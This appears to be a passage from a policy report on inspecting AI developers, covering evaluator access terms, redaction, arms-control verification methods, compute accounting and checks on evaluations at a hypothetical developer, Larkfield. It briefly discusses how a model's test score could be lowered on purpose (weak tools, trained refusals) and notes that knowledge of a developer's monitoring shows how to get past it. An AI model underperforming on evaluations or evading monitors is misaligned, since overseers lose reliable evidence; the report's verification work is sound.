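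A published list of refused requests would help. If Larkfield's inspectors make 80 requests and the company refuses six, readers should learn what the six were about. Refusals scattered across the company may mean little, but if all six concern the backup system, they would undermine the claim that Larkfield deleted its logs.

Anthropic's terms with METR make exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but press accounts differ on how these work. NDTV reports that METR cannot access this material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic can have it removed from METR's published reports. A mandate should state whether inspectors are denied such material or can read it but may have to leave it out of their reports, because an inspector who has read a passage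 can judge whether redacting it is fair.

Legal privilege also needs a careful definition. It protects a client's communications with its lawyers, and a developer fighting lawsuits will involve lawyers in almost every discussion of an incident. OpenAI is now in that position, because California has sued it over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Larkfield's mandate should keep logs and other factual records open to inspectors even when a lawyer also holds a copy.

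### Conversations with staff

Inspectors can see from Larkfield's test log that four runs are missing, but they need a person to explain why. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Apollo may talk only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

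Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees. She added that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

The right to ask mostly helps an inspector who already knows whom to ask for. An engineer who noticed something odd and has told nobody would still have to come forward in front of the company. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and AI Evaluator Forum's letter also calls for candid one-to-one conversations. A private conversation may be the only way for an inspector checking a deletion claim to hear about a copy on someone's laptop.

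A mandate must also settle how inspectors may use what employees tell them. Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if it can establish it independently or if OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose a Larkfield engineer mentions over coffee that somebody deleted four failed runs before exporting the test log. Under terms like Apollo's, the inspectors can use the remark in two ways. They can look for independent proof, perhaps in the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers. If it numbered the test jobs 1 to 9 and the exported log starts at 5, they no longer need to rely on the engineer's remark. Otherwise, they can ask Larkfield to attest that the log is complete. If the company refuses, they can report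 the refusal, and readers will infer that the log is incomplete.

The rule has some merit. Casual remarks are often wrong, and a company takes a bigger risk in signing a false statement than an engineer does in misremembering. But a request for attestation can expose the source. If only three people knew about the deleted runs, Larkfield would quickly work out who had talked. Inspectors can partly hide the source by asking for attestations on a fixed list of points in every inspection, whether or not anyone has raised them.

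### Time on site

The length of this year's visits to OpenAI has varied widely. The three Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, of which OpenAI at first allowed only two, giving them at most 18 working days between them. The summer pilot covered 16 weekdays, or 32 working days for its two researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days if they all work full time.

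Too little time also makes the results less accurate. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The length of a visit should therefore be based on the list of checks, and inspectors should return to confirm any fixes the developer has promised.

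Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, according to CNA. The mandate could include a cooling-off clause that stops inspectors from joining a competitor for a time after the visit. The period could depend on what the inspector saw, with perhaps six months for someone who read the training code and no restriction for someone who only checked the test log.

### Redaction, publication and disputes

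METR's publication rights changed considerably during 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post itself. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

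The October agreement with Anthropic went much further. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic had recently become more open. Evaluators can evidently negotiate better terms, at least while the talks have public attention.

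Redactions that nobody may disclose are a serious flaw because they can make a clean report uninformative. Suppose a reader thinks Larkfield's claim to have passed the test has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that the inspectors catch 80% of false claims and never make a false accusation. If they publish everything they find, a clean report raises the chance that the claim is true to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If Larkfield can remove any finding without leaving a trace, a clean report will appear whether the claim is true or false, so the chance stays at 50%.

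A veto over publication does less damage than this if readers know about the inspection. If they don't, Larkfield could quietly hire three inspectors and publish one clean report. If the claim is false and the inspectors work independently, the chance that at least one misses the problem is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A clean report would then raise the reader's confidence in the claim only to 67%. Larkfield could prevent the suspicion that it is hiding other reports by announcing every inspection on the day it starts, because people would notice if a report never came.

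Apollo's terms avoid the worst case. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and the detection of subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions, so readers will know when something is missing. They may still be unable to check how Apollo reached its view, which Infobae identifies as a point of dispute.

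Some redaction disputes are unavoidable, because a detail the developer regards as crucial intellectual property may also be the one that shows the risk. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing the hidden text, but readers then have two opposing statements and no way to decide between them. A neutral referee who can read the redacted passage would settle more of these disputes, especially if given a deadline.

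OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will have access to the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. The committee can act on evidence that the public never sees, though it belongs to the organisation under inspection.

### Retaliation, and the dismissals at OpenAI

A developer that dislikes a report can sue the inspectors or stop paying them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that inspectors can count on after an unflattering finding. METR's funding is fairly secure, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for their work, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models.

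Employees who help inspectors have more to lose. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reported the employees' concerns but included no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals. Korbak's role makes the timing look bad, but it doesn't show that his contact with evaluators contributed to his dismissal.

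A mandate can't stop a company from dismissing people, but it can require the company to tell inspectors promptly when one of their contacts leaves, and to release that person from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a final interview. If Larkfield's backup engineer leaves in the second week of the inspection, the inspectors should be able to phone her the following week.

### Measured against the letter

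The letter's five conditions can be used to compare the two programmes. Its signatories offer AEF-1 as an example of fuller terms and cite early use of that standard by METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | Met by METR. Not met by Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic | Partly met. Apollo writes its own conclusions; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
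| Several organisations with different expertise | Mostly met, with work on general risk, biology and model behaviour | Partly met. There are four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness about methods, access and findings | Mostly met for METR. Not met at the lowest level, where Anthropic must approve publication | Partly met. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can hold back the evidence |
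| Protection from retaliation | Partly met. METR has its own funding and may criticise redactions publicly | Weak for Apollo and Goodfire, which depend on OpenAI for their fees |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Mostly met for METR, apart from privileged and architectural information | Not met. OpenAI limits the models, periods, questions and staff |

Even METR's access at Anthropic falls a little short, because the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, not for a model's architecture, which belongs to Anthropic.

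Critics of OpenAI focus mostly on the last row. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", but accepted less access seven weeks later.

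OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. An assessor checking one claim about one training run may not need to see everything an employee can.

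But "employee-like access" was OpenAI's own phrase, and the company did not need an industry standard to keep that promise. Anthropic had agreed to something close to it a month earlier. The programme is still a real improvement on the terms of June, when OpenAI's communications staff had a say over METR's whole post. It is probably fairest to call it a useful set of limited inspections whose name overstates the access given.

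### The White House accord

OpenAI also says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge of 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it too. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to engage an auditor.

In OpenAI's words, the signatories agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a modest commitment, since a company could meet it with a review of its access passwords and shutdown procedures, without anyone examining a model. The accord also does not specify who counts as independent, as Desai had objected, and OpenAI's summary contains nothing about publication. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, which shows how much less the accord requires than Altman had promised.

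A law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei wants, would stop a developer from ending the arrangement after an unfavorable report, but it would also have to set the terms. If Congress only required every developer to admit an evaluator, Larkfield could comply while limiting the evaluator to a narrow question and interviews with five approved employees, and keeping the right to block the report.

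### A model mandate for Larkfield

Readers can judge a report only if the inspectors were free to describe the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, lists six kinds of context that an evaluation report should disclose: who the auditors are, the scope, the method, the resources they had access to, the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. The mandate must permit all six.

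The model clauses below apply this to Larkfield. The deadlines are suggestions. A missing clause makes the report worthless if, without it, readers can't tell a clean result from a hidden problem or the inspectors can't check the claim at all.

| Clause | Model wording | If the clause is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Inspectors will check whether the checkpoint with this hash passed this test on this date, and whether Larkfield has deleted the logs of this training run. | **Worthless.** The report may concern a different model or different logs. |
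| Access | Inspectors may examine every system that could hold evidence on these claims, including backups. | **Worthless** for deletion, and weak for the test. |
| Limits and refusals | Inspectors will publish the limits of their access and a list of refused requests, with reasons. | **Worthless.** "We found nothing" may mean "we could not look". |
| Publication | Larkfield will announce the inspection on its first day. Inspectors will publish without its approval. | **Worthless** if nobody outside knows of the inspection, because Larkfield can bury a bad report. |
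| Redaction | Larkfield has ten working days to request redactions in listed categories. The report will mark each one. | **Worthless.** Larkfield could remove the main finding without trace. |
| Team | Larkfield may reject an inspector only for a stated security reason. | Weaker. Larkfield can exclude the best people. |
| Staff | Inspectors may speak privately to any employee, including one who has left. | Weaker. Inspectors must rely on records and chosen witnesses. |
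| Attestation | Larkfield will confirm or decline to confirm a statement within five working days. Inspectors may report a refusal. | Weaker. Useful remarks may never reach the report. |
| Time | Inspectors will stay until they finish the listed checks, and will return once to check fixes. | Weaker, if the report gives the hours worked. |
| Disputes | A neutral referee who may read the disputed text will decide within ten working days. | Weaker. Readers must choose between two opposing statements. |
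| Retaliation | Larkfield will not sue, withhold payment or punish staff because of an honest finding or interview. | Weaker. Inspectors and witnesses may hold back. |
| Cooling-off | Inspectors who read the training code will not join a competitor for six months. | Little effect on the report, but Larkfield may show inspectors less. |

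## Protecting secrets while inspectors work

A mandate lets inspectors open Larkfield's systems, which also gives them a chance to take secrets. Contract clauses on redaction and confidentiality reduce that risk. The rest of the protection depends on what the inspectors can see, whose machines they use, and what they take out of the building. Each protective measure also hides something from the inspectors, sometimes what they came to check.

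### What a developer or a state could lose

Larkfield has to keep its security weaknesses secret, as well as its weights, training methods and customers' data. An inspector who studies how Larkfield monitors its models learns how to get past the monitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

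A state has military secrets to protect as well. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that inspections are more likely to expose military weaknesses when a technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. They argue that monitoring is hardest when outsiders also can't tell civilian from military uses. AI models tend to have both problems. For example, the computers that run a climate model could also run simulations for war planning.

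A state may obstruct inspectors even if it is keeping the agreement. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack.

### Escorts, covers and managed access

The simplest protection is to escort the inspectors and cover whatever they don't need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for this, which it calls *managed access*. They apply when one state suspects another of a breach and requests an inspection at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the visit goes roughly as follows:

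1. The host briefs the inspectors and points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The inspectors list the places they want to enter, and the two sides negotiate how much they may see and do in each.
3. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them.
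4. For anything it has hidden, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is not connected with the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
5. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they had and how far it allowed them to do their job.

The duty to offer an alternative matters most here. Without it, a host could cover everything and still claim to have cooperated.

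These rules have barely been tested, since no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. They also need two changes to suit an AI developer. Logging off the computers does little to hinder an inspection of a chemical plant, but inspectors at Larkfield need to examine the computers. Timing is a bigger problem, because the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Chemical residues may well survive four and a half days of cleaning, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. Larkfield should therefore hand over hashes of its logs before negotiations over access begin. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the logs' contents, but they would expose any later change.

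### Machines that stay and files that nobody copies

Inspectors can also leave their equipment at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows photographs and plans to stay locked up at the inspected site, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise provides for a secure environment on the company's premises. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", though developers evidently found it feasible once they wanted it.

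The drawback is that inspectors work on a computer that somebody else controls and may be monitoring. They may not be able to install their own analysis tools, and they can't send a puzzling file to a specialist at home. Larkfield could address some of these problems by letting the inspectors set up the machine themselves from an agreed list of software.

A stricter rule is read-only viewing, in which inspectors can open a file but not copy it. This works for a risk review or a test log but not for weights, because nobody can learn much by looking at a trillion numbers. Tlaie and Farrell describe a more practical arrangement, *de facto white-box* access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

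An inspector who leaves without a copy of a file may later be unable to prove what it contained. Larkfield could edit the file the next day and accuse the inspector of misreading it. Inspectors should therefore compute the file's hash while they have it open, and take the hash with them.

None of this stops inspectors from remembering what they read, so their employer needs rules too. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organisation sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise with mock questioning and learn, among other things, not to confirm that METR does *not* have access to a model, because someone could work out by elimination which models it does have. This secrecy means that colleagues outside the project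 can't easily check the work.

### Yes-or-no answers from an information barrier

Inspectors of nuclear warheads need to know that an object is a weapon, but seeing how it works would spread knowledge of weapon design. An *information barrier* lets them test the object without either side seeing the measurements. As Mykkeltveit (2012) describes it, the barrier takes data from a measuring device, compares them with criteria fixed in advance, and shows only a pass or a fail.

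Norway and the United Kingdom began to develop one together in 2007. It relies on the fact that weapons plutonium is mostly one isotope, plutonium-239, with a smaller amount of plutonium-240. A state may regard the exact mixture in its warheads as secret, so the device tests only whether the ratio of the two is above an agreed threshold:

1. The host brings out a closed container. Both sides see the container, but the inspectors do not see inside it.
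2. A detector picks up gamma rays from the container. Their pattern depends on the isotopes, so this measurement is secret, and neither side sees it.
3. Electronics in a closed unit calculate the ratio and compare it with the threshold. Neither side sees the calculation.
4. A green or red light comes on, and both sides see it.

The light is useful only if both sides trust the unit. A unit built by the host might show green for an empty box, and one built by the inspectors might secretly store the measurement. The two countries therefore agreed on a single design, and each built a prototype from it, according to Hoibraten (2011). In an early exercise they used cobalt-60, a radioactive substance that involves no weapons secrets, instead of plutonium.

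*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes how the team then built the device from standard commercial components. They wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in a language close to the processor's own instructions, to learn which version was easier to check. In 2012 they used the device to measure plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then changed it to make it more accurate. In 2015 they still called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field.

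A shared design doesn't rule out tampering with one particular unit. The two sides could build ten identical units and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement. The inspectors could then take apart several of the unused units.

Even a perfect device would establish very little, because a green light shows only that the container holds plutonium of a certain grade, not that it holds a warhead. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that nobody can prove an object is a warhead without opening it, so any scheme will leave some uncertainty.

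Enough yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret. If the inspectors could change the threshold after each measurement, each answer could halve the range of possible ratios, so ten answers could narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size. The two sides should therefore fix the threshold beforehand and limit the number of measurements.

At an AI developer, a barrier suits narrow questions, such as whether a model scored above 80% on a test. It doesn't suit questions that need judgement, such as whether Larkfield's monitoring is good enough, and it can't reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

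### A data centre that both sides have checked

A small box can process a gamma-ray measurement, but checking AI work can require rerunning large models on many AI chips. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre for these checks.

While the Prover (the side under inspection) runs its own data centre, the centre produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them, much as a hash does. The Prover later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, whose computers confirm that the data match the commitments. The Verifier encrypts its tests before sending them, so that the Prover can't prepare for them. The neutral centre runs the tests on the Prover's data and releases only the results.

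A test could still be a program for stealing the Prover's secrets. Each side therefore reviews the other's code before it runs, although the content of the test can stay secret. Limiting the result to a single word also helps, because a malicious test could then leak very little.

This is the most demanding form of protection, and nobody has yet built such a centre for rival states. Both sides would have to inspect all the hardware and then watch it continuously. Harack and colleagues concede that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and warns that the security features in existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and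 colleagues, 2025) says that small trusted clusters still have to be built, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation.

A domestic inspection could use a much smaller setup, such as a hundred chips in a locked room, with Larkfield and its inspectors each holding one key.

### A worked example: did the training run exceed the limit?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Larkfield says its largest run stayed below the limit, but it does not want to reveal its training recipe. The figures here are invented.

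Larkfield has 20,000 chips, each of which can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run that breaks the limit therefore needs at least 10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸), or 27.8 million chip-hours. Over the 100 days in question, the chips provided 20,000 × 2,400 = 48 million chip-hours, which is enough for a violation, so the chip count alone can't rule one out. With only 11,000 chips, Larkfield would have had 26.4 million chip-hours, and the inspection could have ended with the count.

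Larkfield declares that the large run took 18 million chip-hours and that the other 30 million went to serving customers and running small experiments. The inspector assumes that the chips worked at top speed throughout the large run, which gives the largest size the run could have had. To break the limit, Larkfield would have had to hide another 9.8 million chip-hours of the run among the other work. The inspector must therefore check whether about a third of that other work is fake. Scher and Thiergart call this approach *compute accounting*. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

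Larkfield divides its work into blocks of 1,000 chip-hours. The check uses a sealed machine, which is the locked room with a hundred chips.

| Step | What Larkfield sees | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the limit, the chips' top speed and the sealed machine's program. | Everything | Everything |
| The inspector counts the chips under escort. | Which racks the inspector visits | The number and model of the chips, but not what they are computing |
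| As each block of work ends, Larkfield gives the inspector its hash. | Its own full records | The hash, the chip-hours and a label such as "customer use" |
| After 100 days, the inspector draws 12 blocks of the other work at random and adds the first block of the large run. | The 13 block numbers, which it could not have known earlier | The 13 block numbers |
| Larkfield loads those records into the sealed machine, which checks the hashes and runs the work again. | Its own records, but not the machine's calculations | Only that the machine is running |
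| The machine displays "consistent", "inconsistent" or "could not run". | The result | The result |

If a third of the other work were fake, the chance that all 12 random blocks were genuine would be about 0.67¹², or less than 1%. Rerunning the first block of the large run shows whether training began from random numbers or from an existing model whose training had already used part of the limit. A more careful inspector would also draw later blocks from the large run, in case Larkfield swapped in another model halfway. Rerunning 13 blocks takes 13,000 chip-hours, or between five and six days on a hundred chips.

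The inspector learns nothing about the recipe, but learns how many chips Larkfield has and how it splits their time. Larkfield could hide that split by letting the sealed machine add up the chip-hours, but it could not easily hide the number of chips.

The check covers only the chips the inspector knows about, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to cheat would spread a run over many small sites. Larkfield might also write code that looks genuine when someone reruns a small part of it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code among the unsolved problems.

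### When shielding goes too far

A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment showed Norway and the United Kingdom how protecting secrets can defeat an inspection. British staff played the host, a fictional nuclear power, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The host was told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. It withheld the building plans, described the building in ambiguous language and would not discuss how it made its weapon containers, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or whether the host could fool their radiation detector. They also left unsure what part the building played in dismantling warheads. The two countries concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, because a host that has to improvise will be extremely cautious.

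Shielding goes too far when the hidden part is big enough to conceal a violation. In the compute example, suppose Larkfield refuses to open 5 million chip-hours of work because it was for the military. Even if all of it secretly belonged to the large run, the run would total 23 million chip-hours, below the 27.8 million needed for a violation. The inspector can accept the refusal but has to draw 22 blocks from the remaining work instead of 12 to be equally confident. If Larkfield withholds 12 million chip-hours, the run could total 30 million, and no amount of sampling from the rest can rule out a violation.

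Larkfield's claim to have deleted its logs leaves almost no room for shielding, because a copy could fit on one covered disk.

An inspector who reaches this point should record the claim as *not checked*, which is different from both "confirmed" and "contradicted". The phrase "we found no violation" would be true but misleading. For the refusal of 12 million chip-hours, the entry could read:

- **Claim:** The largest training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.
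- **Result:** Not checked.
- **What Larkfield withheld:** Records of 12 million chip-hours, which it described as military work.
- **Alternative offered:** The inspectors proposed to test these records in the sealed machine. Larkfield declined.
- **What remains possible:** A run of up to 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations.

Inspectors can say more about a secret if they have seen it. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received both the full and the redacted drafts and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions (METR, 2025). If an information barrier is used, the inspectors don't see the secret either, so their report should identify the device used in the test, give the hash of its program, and state who built the device and who had custody of it before the test.

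## Verifying an evaluation on the developer's premises

Larkfield's first claim is that its newest model passed the agreed test. The test measures skill at breaking into computer systems, so the model passes by scoring below a limit, and Larkfield benefits if the model looks less capable. Larkfield could lower the score by giving the model poor tools or too little time, or by training it to refuse the test's tasks.

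Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a sound evaluation between rival states: the inspector has the right model, both sides' secrets are safe, and the test measures the property that matters. They consider the first two mostly narrow technical problems and the third a long-term scientific one. At Larkfield, an inspector can work through eight steps:

1. Fix the claim and the pass mark.
2. Record the hash of the checkpoint.
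3. Confirm that the tools, prompts and settings match the agreed ones.
4. Keep the test questions secret.
5. Run the test, or watch Larkfield run it.
6. Run a random sample of the work again.
7. Check that the tested model is the one in use.
8. Sign a result that states its limits.

### Before the test

Researchers in many fields *preregister* their studies, committing to a method before they collect any data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this best practice for AI too. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model.

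Larkfield's claim might read: "With the agreed tools and up to 50 million tokens per task, the model solves fewer than 70% of tasks of this kind at the first attempt." (*Tokens* are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Without "at the first attempt", the two sides could later argue about whether a task counts as solved when one attempt in ten succeeds.

Baker and colleagues point out that even after a score has been verified as below a limit, someone must separately analyse whether that limit addresses the real concern. The inspector certifies the score and should leave the choice of limit to the people who negotiated it.

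The inspector next computes the checkpoint's hash on the machine that will run the test, before Larkfield sees any questions. If Larkfield saw the questions first, it could train the model to fail them and then present the new version for hashing.

An evaluation's settings can change its score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and retries failed steps. It also cites hacking exercises in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes the model with that harness and budget, and is not a ceiling on its abilities. Larkfield could therefore run an honest test on a small budget and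 pass easily, so the agreed budget should match what a capable attacker could use. The inspector also needs to know whether Larkfield's safety filters were on, because if the model refuses 30 tasks, it will seem to have failed them.

Evaluators need practice runs to find good settings, and the International Network wants them to keep the practice tasks separate from the final ones. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. A final test of 200 tasks would then need a pool of roughly 670 to 1,000, although the Network acknowledges that the absolute number of practice tasks matters more than the percentage.

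The two sides can confirm the settings with a *manifest*, a signed list of hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, prompt, scoring guide and software. Before each evaluation, a protected part of the processor measures what it has loaded and signs the result, which an outside verifier compares with the published hashes. Inspectors who don't trust Larkfield's processors could compute the same hashes themselves.

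The questions also need protection. The *AITE Overview* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on data they have not seen, inside an environment that NIST controls. At Larkfield, the inspector has to bring the questions into the developer's own building. The inspector can carry them on an encrypted drive and open it only after recording the hashes, but should assume that Larkfield will have seen them by the end of the day and that a second test would need new ones.

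### Reviewing, witnessing or testing independently

The inspector can read Larkfield's records of a past test, watch the company run a test, or run a separate one. The hours below are assumptions for a test of 200 tasks.

| Role | Work | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing records | 40 hours | Runs that Larkfield left out, altered transcripts, and faults in the test environment that left no trace |
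| Witnessing Larkfield's test | 80 hours | Earlier failures, a model that Larkfield prepared for the occasion, and a poor choice of tasks or tools |
| Running an independent test | 240 hours, plus computing | Abilities that the inspector lacks the time or skill to draw out, and how Larkfield ran its own test |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before METR's staff received employee-level access. Reviewing requires few resources, and it is the only one of the three roles that deals directly with a past test. If an inspector witnesses Larkfield's model scoring 60% this week, last month's reported 58% becomes more believable, but the inspector still hasn't shown that last month's test took place.

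Good records make a review much more useful. The International Network recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. An inspector who finds five runs labelled "final" can then ask why there is more than one.

Scher and Thiergart write that a developer's self-reported results provide "very little confidence" on their own, and suggest that international inspectors could observe the tests alongside the developer's researchers. They add that an inspector with enough access to verify the model may also be able to learn its secrets.

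The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes for outside assessment: confirming a developer's results, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Reviewing and witnessing mostly serve the first purpose. For Larkfield, a reasonable compromise is to review the old records and witness a new run on tasks that the inspector has chosen. This would take about 120 hours, half as many as a full independent test.

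Because Larkfield benefits from a low score, the inspector should also retest a small random sample of the failed tasks with better tools. Suppose the model solves 120 of the 200 tasks, and the inspector retests 20 of the 80 failures. If the model now solves five, it could probably solve about a quarter of all 80 with better tools. That would bring its total to 140, or 70%, and a comfortable pass at the original 60% would have depended on weak tools.

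Between states, international officials could serve as the independent party. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that sets out this arrangement in Article XIII. A new agency could require tests of models that countries had trained within the treaty's limits. Its own officials would run the tests at its facilities or in chip clusters it monitors, using methods it chose. Other countries might learn which tests took place and receive a summary, but they could not access the model without its owner's permission. The agency could share more detail if its head judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

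The article sets no pass mark. The agency would use the results to help decide whether to revise the treaty's thresholds. Having no fixed pass mark allows methods to improve, but a country could reasonably fear that the agency would choose its standard after seeing the score. The agency could reduce this fear by publishing a hash of its test plan beforehand and revealing the plan later.

### Running part of the test again

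*Recomputation* means rerunning part of a recorded computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. It is a strong check on transcripts, because a person who edits one by hand is unlikely to write exactly what the model would have written. However, an unedited transcript may not reproduce exactly either.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds the result down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. In an AI chip, the order depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change. *DiFR* (Karvonen,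 Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). If Larkfield runs the agreed test this way, an inspector with the same software and type of chip can insist on an exact match. Inspectors may eventually be able to use different hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's AI chips on an ordinary processor.

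If Larkfield ran the test in the usual way, the inspector has to distinguish rounding from tampering. DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", does so in four steps:

1. Larkfield records each prompt, the model's output, and the *seed*, a number that fixes the random part of the model's choices.
2. The inspector feeds the whole transcript into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy works out which token it would have chosen, given the same seed and the recorded text so far.
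3. If the two tokens match, the score for that position is zero. Otherwise, it is the gap between the copy's rating of its own choice and its rating of the recorded token.
4. The inspector averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Suppose the transcript has "host", which the copy scores at 9.30, but the copy would have written "port", which it scores at 9.31. Rounding easily explains a gap of 0.01, but would not plausibly explain a gap of 5. The copy starts each position from the recorded text, so one harmless difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

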